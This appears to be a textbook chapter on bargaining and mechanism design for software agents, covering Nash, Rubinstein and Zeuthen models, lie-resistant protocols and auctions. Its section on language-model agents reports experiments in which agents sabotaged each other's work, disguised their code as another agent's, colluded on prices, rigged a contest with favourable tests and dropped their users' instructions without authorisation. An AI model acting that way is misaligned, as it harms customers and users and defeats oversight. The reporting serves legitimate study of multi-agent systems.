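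In the sale of machine parts, delivery within a week cost the workshop another 5 but was worth another 12 to the buyer, so it raised the surplus from 40 to 47. Finding that option was integrative, and setting the price was distributive. The agents cannot separate the two activities, however, because the information that reveals the joint gain also affects how they share it.

At a price of 80 with delivery in a month, each side gains 20. If the buyer's agent admits that faster delivery is worth 12, the workshop's agent can ask for 11 more, which leaves the workshop with 26 and the buyer with 21. If the buyer's agent claims that speed is worth only 6, the workshop may accept an extra 5.50, which leaves the workshop with 20.50 and the buyer with 26.50. But if it claims a value of 4, fast delivery appears to be worth less than the 5 it costs the workshop, and the firms lose the 7 they could have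 gained from it. Two agents with the same owner could compare the true value of 12 with the cost of 5 and choose fast delivery.

Self-interested agents also have to combine cooperation with bargaining when they form a *coalition*, a group that acts together and shares the proceeds. Suppose two delivery firms would each spend 100 on a trip to the same town but could share one truck for 120. Planning the route is a cooperative problem, since both firms can gain from the saving of 80. They still have to bargain over who pays what, and neither will pay more than 100. Such agents can also achieve joint gains without a common goal through auctions, contracts and direct negotiation.

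Agents with a common goal may still need to negotiate because they hold different beliefs. If station A classifies a signal as a vehicle and station B classifies it as an echo, their interests don't conflict. An argument or new evidence can settle the disagreement, and neither station needs to be compensated.

### Language-model agents as peers

The classic designs fix what agents tell each other and when. Agents built on large language models can discuss a task in ordinary language and decide for themselves how to organise it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports how well agents built on the company's Claude models did this when they had to treat each other as peers.

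Agents did well when the work split into nearly independent parts. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but all received the same instructions, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (small units of text). Agents working separately in assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

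The group found about ten flaws per million tokens and the separate agents about three, but much of the group's lead came from its freedom to choose where to search. The separate agents were told to search the core code, while about half of the group's finds lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Still, some of the group's agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and the two methods had only 12 finds in common, so using both would uncover more than either alone.

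Results were worse when agents depended on each other's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared code repository. Some groups had to organise themselves, some had prescribed roles, and some had one agent as chief executive. These arrangements made little difference, and all the games were poor.

The models did differ in how they shared the code. In groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few made it into the common version, often because they conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files. Keeping to separate files avoids collisions, much as dividing the border strip does for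 two sensor stations, but it does not ensure that the agents' code works together.

Another experiment tested whether agents pool what they know. Groups of four discussed a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job, and then voted. Anthropic distributed the facts so that the ones everybody knew favoured the wrong option. All four agents might know the same two points in favour of one candidate, while each also knows a different point in favour of the other. Each agent then knows two points for the first candidate and only one for the second, although the group as a whole knows four for the second.

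In 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, while groups using the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of runs. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' weakness was in how they exchanged partial results. Groups of people often fail in the same way, by discussing what everyone already knows.

Sharing more freely carries a different risk if some reports are false. Anthropic had an agent make a series of decisions, such as choosing a route, from the reports of four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the agent had no warning that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. As the rate of lying rose, Mythos 5's accuracy on routes stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The older cooperative designs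 assume honest reports, so they would have no defence against such lies unless their designers had added one.

Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents started work together, 18 gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They sent requests so often that in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

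Similar agents can cooperate too easily even when their goals compete. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market as sellers with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When given a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Such cooperation benefits the sellers at the expense of their customers, who have no agent taking part.

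The most severe conflicts arose when agents had incompatible instructions and did not know it. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, with every model tested, agents mistook the others' work for deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

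Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that they had conflicting orders, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead agreed to hold a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. After it won, the other two stopped following their own users' instructions, a concession those users had not authorised. The contest stopped the fighting, but it was a bargain over the rules in which one side had an advantage.

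Cooperation can go wrong on everyday tasks even without sabotage. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of users who shared resources, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four such settings. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Depending on the model and setting, agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

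The remedies also depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For the food orders, Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages, which fixed more of the failed orders than rerunning them did.

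## Models of bargaining between self-interested agents

Any price between the workshop's cost of 60 and the buyer's value of 100 leaves both firms better off. If each agent pursues only its own firm's profit, a designer needs a theory of which price they will reach. Three theories come from economics. John Nash derived the outcome from general principles, Ariel Rubinstein from what each side loses by waiting, and the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen from each side's willingness to risk a breakdown.

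### Nash's product of gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, did not model offers and counter-offers. He listed conditions, or *axioms*, that a reasonable outcome should meet, and proved that only one outcome meets them all. In today's terms there are four:

- *Pareto efficiency:* the parties leave no joint gain unused.
- *Symmetry:* if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
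- *Independence of scale:* the units and zero point of each party's utility function make no difference. If two agents divide $100, it should not matter that one counts in dollars and the other in cents.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* if the parties would choose a certain deal from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

The outcome that satisfies all four is the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For the parts, that product is (p − 60) × (100 − p). It is 375 at a price of 75 or 85 and peaks at 400 at a price of 80, where each firm gains 20. The rule also covers deals with several issues. Delivery within a week raises the surplus to 47, and at a price of 88.50 each firm gains 23.50. This raises the product to about 552, so Nash's rule selects fast delivery.

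Nash's proof shows why the solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains rather than, say, their sum. Utilities can be rescaled so that the deal with the highest product gives each party a gain of exactly 1. No available deal can then give the two more than 2 in total. If one did, the parties could hold a lottery with a small chance of that deal and a large chance of the original one, and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1. The available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set of deals, all with total gains of 2 or less. Symmetry and efficiency require the parties to choose 1 each from that set. The same deal is in the real, smaller set, so by the fourth axiom they choose it there too.

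A better alternative for one side moves the price in its favour. If a rival supplier offers the parts for 90, the product becomes (p − 60) × (90 − p), which is largest at p = 75. If instead the workshop has another customer who would pay 70, the price rises to 85. When both firms care only about money, Nash's price is always halfway between their reservation values, so improving one side's alternative by 10 moves the price by 5.

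Equal profits depend on that condition about money. Suppose the buyer is cautious and its utility is the square root of its profit, so it prefers a certain 10 to an even chance of 20 or nothing. The price that maximizes the product of utilities is then about 86.70, and the buyer's profit falls to 13.30. A principal that dislikes risk therefore does worse under Nash's rule, and an agent that overstates its principal's caution reduces the principal's profit.

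Without money, the agents' gains may not even be comparable. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. The swap raises Bill's utility by 12 and Jack's by 5, and the product of these gains, 60, is the highest they can reach. Nash chose each boy's units arbitrarily, so the figures don't show that Bill gets the better bargain. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would turn the 5 into a 10 and leave the chosen swap unchanged.

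### The disputed axiom

Of the four axioms, independence of irrelevant alternatives has attracted the most criticism. Suppose the buyer's firm forbids its agent to pay more than 80. Nash's price stays at 80, because that deal is still available. But 80 is now the best price the workshop could get, while the buyer's best possible price is still 60. One can reasonably argue that the workshop's prospects have worsened and that the price should therefore fall.

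In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proved that a different set of four axioms, with *monotonicity* replacing the disputed one, also leads to a unique solution. Roughly, if new deals let one party get more at every level of the other's gain, without raising the other's maximum gain, the first party should not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose each side could gain at most 100 and the best compromise gives each 75. A new deal then becomes available that gives the workshop 100 and the buyer 70. Whatever the workshop receives, the buyer can now get at least as much as before. But the new deal raises the product of their gains from 5,625 to 7,000, so Nash's rule selects it and the buyer's gain falls from 75 to 70.

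Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, each party receives the same fraction of the most it could gain. In this example, a lottery between the new deal and the buyer's favourite gives each side about 77. In the parts example, each firm could gain at most 40 if there is no spending limit, so the price is again 80. With the limit of 80, the workshop could gain at most 20 and the buyer 40, so a price of about 73.30 gives each firm two-thirds of its maximum.

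This makes spending limits profitable for the buyer. Nash's rule is less sensitive to them, but a binding limit of 70 would still lower the price to 70, compared with 68 under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Researchers on software agents have mostly kept Nash's product. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) use it as a reasonable bargaining outcome, without assuming the disputed axiom, in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*.

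### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Nash's rule does not explain how the agents would arrive at 80, or why one of them would not hold out for more. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) describes a process in which two players divide a pie of size 1 by alternating offers. There is no final round, but the players lose by delaying. In the best-known version, each player has a *discount factor* d between 0 and 1, so that a gain of 1 in the next round is worth d now. A patient player has a discount factor close to 1.

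Let d1 be the first proposer's discount factor and d2 the responder's. Call x the share that the first player keeps whenever it proposes, and y the share that the second keeps whenever it proposes. If the second player refuses an offer, it can expect y one round later, which is worth d2 × y now. The first player therefore offers exactly that much:

1 − x = d2 × y

By the same reasoning, when the second player proposes,

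1 − y = d1 × x.

Substituting y = 1 − d1 × x into the first equation gives

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1 × d2).

Suppose the buyer proposes first, and the discount factors are 0.9 for the buyer and 0.8 for the workshop. The buyer's share is 0.2 / 0.28, or about 71.4% of the surplus of 40. The buyer therefore gains 28.60 and pays about 71.40 (the percentage and the price match by coincidence). The workshop gains 11.40. It could refuse and ask for 74.30 in the next round, which the buyer would accept, but a gain of 14.30 one round later is worth only 11.40 now.

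The agents agree at once because the proposer can calculate the least that the responder will accept, and the responder can calculate that refusing would bring nothing better. Neither would learn anything from further rounds, and each round would shrink what they have to share. The argument requires a *perfect equilibrium*, in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's at every point in the talks, even at points they never reach. This excludes empty threats. The workshop's agent might announce that it will refuse anything below 90, but if the buyer's agent offered 72 anyway, the workshop would do better to accept than to carry out the threat.

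The first proposer has an advantage, which shrinks as delay takes less value from a deal. With discount factors of 0.9 on both sides, the price is about 78.90 if the buyer opens and 81.10 if the workshop does. At 0.99 the two prices are 79.90 and 80.10, so when both sides are equally and almost perfectly patient, Rubinstein's process leads to Nash's price. Unequal patience keeps the price away from Nash's even when rounds are very short. With the original factors of 0.9 and 0.8 per round, dividing each round into many tiny ones would bring the price close to 72.80 whoever opened.

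A deadline changes the result too. If the buyer makes the only offer, it takes the whole surplus of 40. If it makes the first and last offers, the same kind of calculation gives it 36.80 with three rounds and 32.80 with seven. Its gain approaches 28.60 as the number of rounds grows. The form of the delay cost matters even more. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed amount for each round instead of discounting. If the buyer makes the first offer and each round costs it 1 and the workshop 2, the buyer takes the entire surplus and pays 60. If these costs are reversed, the buyer pays 99. This version is hard to believe as a prediction because a tiny difference in costs determines almost the entire split.

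Nash's and Rubinstein's theories also differ about outside options. The rival supplier at 90 lowered Nash's price from 80 to 75. In Rubinstein's process, with equal and high patience, the price would stay near 80. The buyer already expects to gain about 20 from the workshop and would gain only 10 by leaving, so its threat to leave is not credible. A designer who applies Nash's rule therefore has to decide whether the disagreement point is what the parties get while they are still bargaining or what they get once one of them leaves, since the two can lead to different prices.

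Small changes to the rules can reverse the first proposer's advantage. Miettinen and Perea (2015), in *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, let both players publicly commit to a share before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share. With a long horizon and negligible commitment costs, each player gets the share the other would have received without commitment. If both discount factors are 0.9 and the buyer makes the first offer, the price rises from 78.90 to 81.10.

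People do not bargain quite as the model predicts. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning and fairness, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. Players' opening proposals partly reflected what had happened in the previous round of the experiment, and a model had to include a bias towards refusing unequal offers to fit the data. A program can be built without that bias, but the person it represents may still have it. In *Fundamentals of Multiagent Systems with NetLogo Examples*, Vidal (2006) expects people to demand agents that behave like people, since they would otherwise disagree with the agents' decisions.

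### Monotonic concession and Zeuthen's rule

Rubinstein's agents reason through all the bargaining beforehand and make one offer. *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) presents a protocol in which agents move toward agreement step by step. The agents are postmen who can exchange letters before setting out. Each gains the distance a deal saves it compared with delivering its own letters, which it does if talks fail.

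In the *monotonic concession protocol*, both agents make an offer at the same time. In each later round, an agent may repeat its last offer or concede, but it may never demand more than before. The talks succeed when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If neither agent concedes in a round, the talks fail. Since demands never rise and at least one agent must concede in each round for the talks to continue, the process must end if the number of possible deals is finite.

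Each agent still needs a strategy for deciding when to concede. Zeuthen had proposed one in 1930. Suppose the buyer offers 65 and the workshop asks 90. The buyer would gain 35 at its own price and 10 at the workshop's. If it stands firm and the workshop gives in, it gets 35, but if the workshop also stands firm, it gets nothing. Let q be the probability that the workshop stands firm. Standing firm is worth (1 − q) × 35 to the buyer, and accepting the workshop's price is worth 10. The buyer should therefore stand firm only if q is at most (35 − 10) / 35, or about 0.71. This limit is its *willingness to risk conflict*:

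risk = (gain from own offer − gain from the other's offer) / gain from own offer.

The workshop would gain 30 at its own price and 5 at the buyer's, so its risk is (30 − 5) / 30, or about 0.83. Both would lose 25 by giving in, but if the negotiation broke down, the buyer would lose 35 and the workshop only 30. The buyer's risk is therefore lower, and under Zeuthen's rule the agent with the lower risk concedes. In Vidal's version, it concedes just enough that it will not have to concede again in the next step.

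If the agents use whole-number prices, the talks continue like this:

| Buyer offers | Workshop asks | Buyer's risk | Workshop's risk | Product of gains at buyer's price | Product of gains at workshop's price | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 90 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 175 | 300 | Buyer goes to 71 |
| 71 | 90 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 319 | 300 | Workshop goes to 88 |
| 71 | 88 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 319 | 336 | Buyer goes to 73 |
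| 73 | 88 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 351 | 336 | Workshop goes to 86 |

The next prices are 75, 84, 77, 82, 79 and 80, and the buyer then accepts 80. That is Nash's price, and the products in the table explain why. Write B and W for the gains of the buyer and the workshop, with "own" and "other" for the two offers as each agent sees them. The buyer's risk is lower than the workshop's when

B(other) / B(own) > W(other) / W(own).

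Multiplied out, this means that the product of gains is higher at the workshop's price than at the buyer's. So the agent whose offer has the lower product always concedes, by moving to an offer with a higher product than the other's. The agents cannot settle on a deal while either can still offer one with a higher product. Harsanyi (1956) examined Zeuthen's and Nash's theories together in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein credit him with showing that the two theories are equivalent in this sense.

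Zeuthen's rule has a weakness at the last step. Suppose the agents may name only odd prices, the buyer offers 79 and the workshop asks 81. Each would gain 21 at its own price and 19 at the other's, so their risks are equal and the rule requires both to concede. A coin toss then decides between the two prices, and each gains 20 on average. But an agent that expects the other to concede can gain 21 by refusing to concede itself. If both reason this way, the talks fail and the firms lose their combined gain of 40.

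Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having each agent choose at random at this step whether to concede or stand firm, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by deviating. In this example, each concedes 95% of the time, so both stand firm, and the negotiation fails, once in 400 negotiations. In exchange for this small risk of failure, the extended strategy is an *equilibrium*, meaning that if one designer announces that an agent uses it, no other designer can profit by building an agent with a different strategy. When the postmen may also propose lotteries, such as a coin toss to decide who delivers all the letters, the original rule is already an equilibrium.

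Step-by-step concession can also be slow, especially when there are many possible deals and each concession is small. Vidal describes a one-step alternative, which is possible because both agents can calculate where the process will end. Each agent proposes a deal with the highest product of gains, choosing the one it likes best if there are several. The protocol selects the proposal with the higher product, or picks at random if they tie. In the parts example, both agents would propose 80.

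### Agents that gain or lose while talks continue

The concession protocol does not penalize delay, and in Rubinstein's model delay hurts both players. *Multiagent Negotiation Under Time Constraints* (Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin, 1995) presents a model of alternating offers in which delay hurts some agents and benefits others, and an agent may also leave the negotiation.

For example, suppose one firm is using a crane that another firm needs. The holder earns 2 for every hour it keeps the crane, and the waiting firm loses 3. Both expect that in an hour they would agree on a payment of 20 for handing it over. Waiting would therefore leave the holder with 22 and cost the other firm 23. Any payment between 22 and 23 now is better for both, so neither has a reason to wait. The holder still benefits from being able to earn money during a delay, because it gets at least 2 more now than it would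 have accepted an hour later.

The other agent's ability to leave limits this advantage, so an agent that profits from delay has to consider how long the other will stay. If the waiting firm can hire another crane immediately for 21, it will do that rather than pay 22 or wait another hour. The holder must then accept 21 or less, or lose the payment.

Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin found simple, stable strategies that lead to efficient agreements without delay, even when the environment changes during the talks, and including some cases with incomplete information. The results are weaker with more than two agents. *Negotiations over Time in a Multi-Agent Environment* (Kraus and Wilkenfeld, 1991) showed that delay can be shorter, and in some cases disappear, in its model for three or more agents.

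Agents do not always agree immediately, however. In the crane example, if the holder earned 4 an hour instead of 2, it would want at least 24 today, and the other firm would pay at most 23. It would then be efficient to leave the crane where it is for another hour. Wasteful delay is also possible, even among fully rational agents who know everything about each other. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) had players make further choices in every round that ended without agreement, much as a union and an employer decide during wage talks whether to work normally or disrupt production. If the players are patient enough, this model has several equilibria, some of them inefficient. The possible length of the delay depends on the payoffs during the dispute, not on the players' discount factors, so greater impatience would not necessarily speed up a settlement.

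### What the agents have to know

To calculate a price of 80, an agent needs to know both the seller's minimum of 60 and the buyer's maximum of 100. Nash explicitly assumed that bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Rubinstein's players must also know each other's discount factors. Under Zeuthen's rule, an agent compares its own risk with the other agent's, and it needs the other agent's utility function to calculate the other's risk.

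Small errors can undo the results. Suppose the buyer offers 65, the workshop asks 90, and the buyer's agent wrongly believes the parts cost only 50 to make. It then calculates the workshop's risk as (40 − 15) / 40, or about 0.63, which is lower than its own 0.71, so it waits for the workshop to concede. The workshop's agent uses the correct figures, 0.83 for itself and 0.71 for the buyer, and waits for the buyer to concede. Neither does, so the protocol ends the talks without a deal, even though both agents have followed the rule correctly.

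In Rubinstein's model, a mistake about the other side's patience is enough to delay agreement. If the buyer's agent takes the workshop's discount factor to be 0.7 instead of 0.8, it opens with an offer of about 67.60. The workshop's agent, which would have accepted 71.40, refuses. It then has to work out whether the low offer was a mistake or a sign that the buyer is more patient than it had thought.

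Vidal notes that agents rarely know an opponent's utility function. A common workaround is to assume that whatever benefits one side harms the other equally, so an agent can estimate its opponent's utility by reversing its own. This works tolerably when price is the only issue. If delivery time is also negotiated, the buyer's agent would assume that fast delivery, worth 12 to its own firm, costs the workshop 12 as well. The true cost is 5, so the agent would overlook the joint gain of 7.

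Another possibility, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered, is for the agents to announce their private information before bargaining. But a workshop could raise Nash's price from 80 to 90 by overstating its cost as 80. The announcements are useful only if the rules give the agents a reason to be honest. When both sides' values are private, even the best rules cannot in general ensure that every worthwhile deal is made.

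## Designing rules that make lying unprofitable

Agents that announce their private information before bargaining have a reason to lie. In *Rules of Encounter* (1994), Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin looked for negotiation rules that remove this reason.

*Consenting Agents*, a lecture by Rosenschein and Zlotkin on the same research, describes an imaginary standards meeting. Designers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony want their electronic diaries to arrange appointments with one another. No company can dictate how the others build their agents, but they can all adopt one protocol. Each company then programs whatever strategy serves its own customers best. A company might program its diary to say falsely that the owner is busy on Tuesday, to force a meeting onto Wednesday. The designers need to know in advance which protocols reward such lies.

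Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest five criteria for comparing protocols:

- *Efficiency:* the agents reach Pareto efficient deals, and preferably ones with a high total gain.
- *Stability:* no designer can profit by departing from the recommended strategy.
- *Simplicity:* negotiating takes little computation and few messages.
- *Distribution:* no central decision-maker can become a bottleneck or bring the system down by failing.
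- *Symmetry:* the rules do not favour an agent for an irrelevant reason, such as who made it.

The criteria can conflict, so designers have to decide which matter most. But stability also supports efficiency. If agents can gain by lying, they spend effort guessing each other's secrets, and two agents that try to outwit each other may reach a deal that is bad for both.

How well a protocol works depends on the kind of problem, or *domain*. In a *task-oriented domain*, each agent has a list of jobs it could do alone, and the agents negotiate over who does which. In a *state-oriented domain*, each agent wants to bring about a certain state of the world, and its actions may help or hinder others. For example, one robot may want the orange block on top of the blue one while another wants the reverse. In a *worth-oriented domain*, agents also place some value on states that fall short of their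 ideal, so they can compromise on the goals themselves. Each kind of domain includes the one before it as a special case. Rosenschein and Zlotkin found lying harder to prevent in the two broader kinds, and their clearest results are for task-oriented domains.

### Hidden and invented letters

The main example is again the postmen who exchange letters to shorten their trips. A postman can carry any number of letters without extra effort. The postmen tell each other where their letters must go, then choose the division of letters with the highest product of savings, as Nash's rule requires. If several divisions tie, they choose the one with the highest total saving, and toss a coin if that is also a tie.

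Suppose the post office stands on a circular road 8 km long. Postman A has a letter for a bakery 1 km away in one direction and another for a farm 3 km away in the other. Postman B has a letter for a mill on the far side, 4 km away. Working alone, each would travel 8 km, including the return, but one trip around the circle serves all three addresses. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide who makes the trip, and each travels 4 km on average.

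Now suppose A hides the bakery letter. It appears to need only 6 km for the farm, so it cannot be expected to accept an 8 km trip. B has to pass the mill anyway and loses nothing by taking the farm letter too. The only efficient division gives both letters to B. A then secretly makes the round trip to the bakery, travelling 2 km instead of an average of 4.

A postman can also gain by inventing a letter. Suppose both postmen have letters for a church 2 km from the post office and a shop 1 km away on a different road. Working alone, each would travel 6 km. If both are honest, a coin toss decides who goes to the church (4 km there and back) and who goes to the shop (2 km), so each saves 3 km on average. If A claims to have another letter for a cottage 3 km beyond the shop, B will not take the shop road, because the trip to the cottage and back is 8 km. A therefore gets that road, turns back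 at the shop and saves 4 km. B cannot check whether A went on to the cottage.

### Tossing a coin for all the work

Both lies work because the postmen can divide the letters in only a few ways, and a false claim rules out the divisions the liar dislikes. Rosenschein and Zlotkin call such divisions *pure deals*. A *mixed deal* adds a lottery in which, with probability p, A takes one set of letters and B takes the other, and otherwise they swap sets. In an *all-or-nothing deal*, one of the sets is empty, so the winner stays at the post office while the loser delivers everything.

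Let a and b be the distances that A and B say they would travel alone, and c the distance for delivering all the letters together. If A delivers everything with probability p, it expects to save a − pc, and B expects to save b − (1 − p)c. The product of the savings is highest when they are equal, which gives

p = (a − b + c) / 2c,

and an apparent saving for each postman of (a + b − c) / 2.

On the circular road, honest reports give p = 1/2, and A expects to travel 4 km. If A hides the bakery letter, a falls to 6 and p to 3/8. But A still has to deliver the hidden letter when it wins the lottery. Its expected distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 km, so lying now adds 0.25 km to its expected trip.

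Inventing the cottage letter is even worse for A. It raises A's stated distance to 12 km, and p becomes 3/4. A's real saving falls from 3 km to 1.5 km, because an agent that claims more work of its own has to take on more of the joint work. There is also a one in four chance that B has to make the deliveries and will ask for a letter that does not exist.

That risk disappears if A can produce the letter on demand, for instance by writing a note to "Dear Resident". Rosenschein and Zlotkin call an invented task a *phantom* if the liar cannot produce it and a *decoy* if it can. Decoys can defeat even the all-or-nothing lottery. Suppose A's letters require a 6 km circuit, B's require 4 km, and the best route for all of them together is 7 km. Honest reports save each postman 1.5 km. Now suppose A also claims a letter for a house that is on its own circuit but off the joint route. A's stated distance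 stays at 6 km, but the joint route grows to 9 km, and the probability that A makes the deliveries drops from 9/14 to 11/18. A skips the decoy whenever it does the work itself, so its expected saving rises to 1.72 km. B's saving falls to 0.5 km because it sometimes makes a pointless detour, and the pair's total saving falls from 3 km to 2.22 km.

A can choose a decoy without knowing where B's letters are going. The formula for p can be rewritten as 1/2 + (a − b) / 2c, so if A's own route is the longer one, anything that raises c without raising a reduces A's share of the work. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that an agent in this position can always find a decoy that may help it and cannot hurt it.

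### Which lies remain profitable

Whether a lie pays depends on how the cost of a set of tasks grows as tasks are added. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes, each narrower than the last:

- Costs are *subadditive* if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y). Postmen's costs are subadditive as long as they must return to the post office.
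- Costs are *concave* if a new task never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The decoy house breaks this condition, because it adds nothing to A's circuit but 2 km to the joint route. Postmen's costs are concave if the roads have no loops.
- Costs are *modular* if only the overlap between two sets produces a saving: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y). An example is sending faxes when each connection has a fixed price, however many pages go through.

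This table shows which lies can be profitable for one of two agents:

| Deals allowed | Subadditive costs | Concave costs | Modular costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding, phantoms, decoys | Hiding |
| Mixed | Hiding, decoys, and phantoms if penalties are too low | Hiding | Hiding |
| All-or-nothing | Decoys, and phantoms if penalties are too low | None | None |

When costs are concave, all-or-nothing deals stop decoys from benefiting the liar. The other agent saves (a + b − c) / 2, where a is the liar's stated cost, b is the other agent's cost and c is the joint cost. A decoy raises a at least as much as it raises c, so the other agent's saving cannot fall. The decoy also cannot increase the total real saving, so the liar cannot gain.

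Hiding a task is the most persistent kind of lie. Suppose two offices both have to fax Paris, where a connection costs 2, and Tokyo, where it costs 4. If both are honest under pure deals, a coin toss decides who faxes which city, and each office saves 3 on average. If one office hides its Paris fax, it seems to need only Tokyo, at a cost of 4. The best apparent division now assigns it Paris, which seems to save each office 2. The liar really saves 4, because it had to fax both cities and would have spent 6 on its own.

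General mixed deals do not solve this problem. Suppose six addresses each require a separate 2 km round trip, and two postmen, A and B, each have letters for five of them, with four addresses in common. Honest reports save each postman 4 km. If A hides a letter for a shared address, the two may agree on a lottery that gives A a 3/4 chance of visiting only two addresses, including the hidden letter's. A then saves 4.5 km on average. With an all-or-nothing lottery, A would save only about 3.83 km, less than honesty would save.

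For honest agents with subadditive costs, restricting the protocol to all-or-nothing deals does not reduce the expected total saving, but it makes the result riskier because a lottery assigns all the deliveries to one postman. The calculations include only expected distance, so a risk-averse principal might prefer a protocol that allows some lying. The agents also need a lottery they both trust and a way to enforce its result.

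*Protocols for Negotiation in literature*, a summary of the book, lists further assumptions: agents ignore how today's deal affects future ones, they can all do the same things at the same cost, and they cannot pay each other. So the postmen, unlike Sandholm's delivery companies, cannot trade tasks for money.

### The second-price auction

Payments can also encourage honesty. Rosenschein and Zlotkin describe a telephone that collects bids from long-distance carriers each time its owner makes a call. Suppose the lowest prices per minute that three carriers could accept are 18, 20 and 23 cents. If the lowest bidder wins and is paid what it bid, the first carrier has a reason to bid more than 18 cents, and it may then lose the call to a carrier with higher costs.

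In a *second-price auction*, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If all three carriers bid honestly, the first wins and receives 20. Bidding 19 would not change that payment, and bidding 21 would lose the call. Bidding below 18 could only win it extra calls at a loss. For example, if it bid 1 cent and a rival bid 10, it would have to carry the call for 10. Honesty is therefore the carrier's best strategy whatever the others bid, so it has no reason to spend money studying its rivals.

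The caller pays 20 cents instead of 18, and Rosenschein and Zlotkin treat the extra 2 cents as the price of honesty. But this comparison makes the ordinary auction look cheaper than it is, because a carrier that is paid what it bids would rarely ask for only 18. In the earlier example of a machine with a cost of 4 and an honest rival whose cost is equally likely to be 4.50 or 5.50, the customer pays 5 on average under either rule. Under the second-price rule, however, the cheaper machine always gets the job, and its average profit rises from 0.75 to 1.

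Rules are *incentive compatible* if each party does best by reporting its private information truthfully. The second-price auction is also *strategy-proof*, which means that honesty is best whatever the other participants do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a weaker guarantee for their postmen, that each does best by being honest if the other is honest too.

Finding such rules is a problem in *mechanism design*, the branch of game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules under which self-interested parties will produce it. The *revelation principle*, one of the field's basic results, holds that if some set of rules achieves a result in equilibrium, so can rules that ask the parties directly for their private information and make honest answers an equilibrium. The new rules apply each party's original strategy on its behalf. If a carrier with a cost of 18 would have bid 21,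 it can report 18 to a program that bids 21 for it. The principle does not guarantee that rules producing the desired result exist.

A protocol may have several equilibria, some of them wasteful, and economists often want rules that leave only good ones. Zlotkin and Rosenschein have an easier task than most economists here, because software designers can agree on one good equilibrium and program their agents to play it.

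### Whether language-model agents follow the incentives

Rosenschein and Zlotkin expected game theory to fit programs better than people, because a program can have a fixed strategy and an explicit utility function. An agent built on a language model may have neither. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) notes that people often depart from honest play even in strategy-proof auctions, where they have to understand that their bid affects their chance of winning but not the price they pay.

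The most extensive test with language models concerns matching, which assigns people to places without using prices. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had agents play job seekers and companies, students and high schools, or parents and nurseries in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* Each market had five applicants and five institutions with one place each. Each applicant's agent received the applicant's true ranking of the institutions and could then submit either that ranking or a false one.

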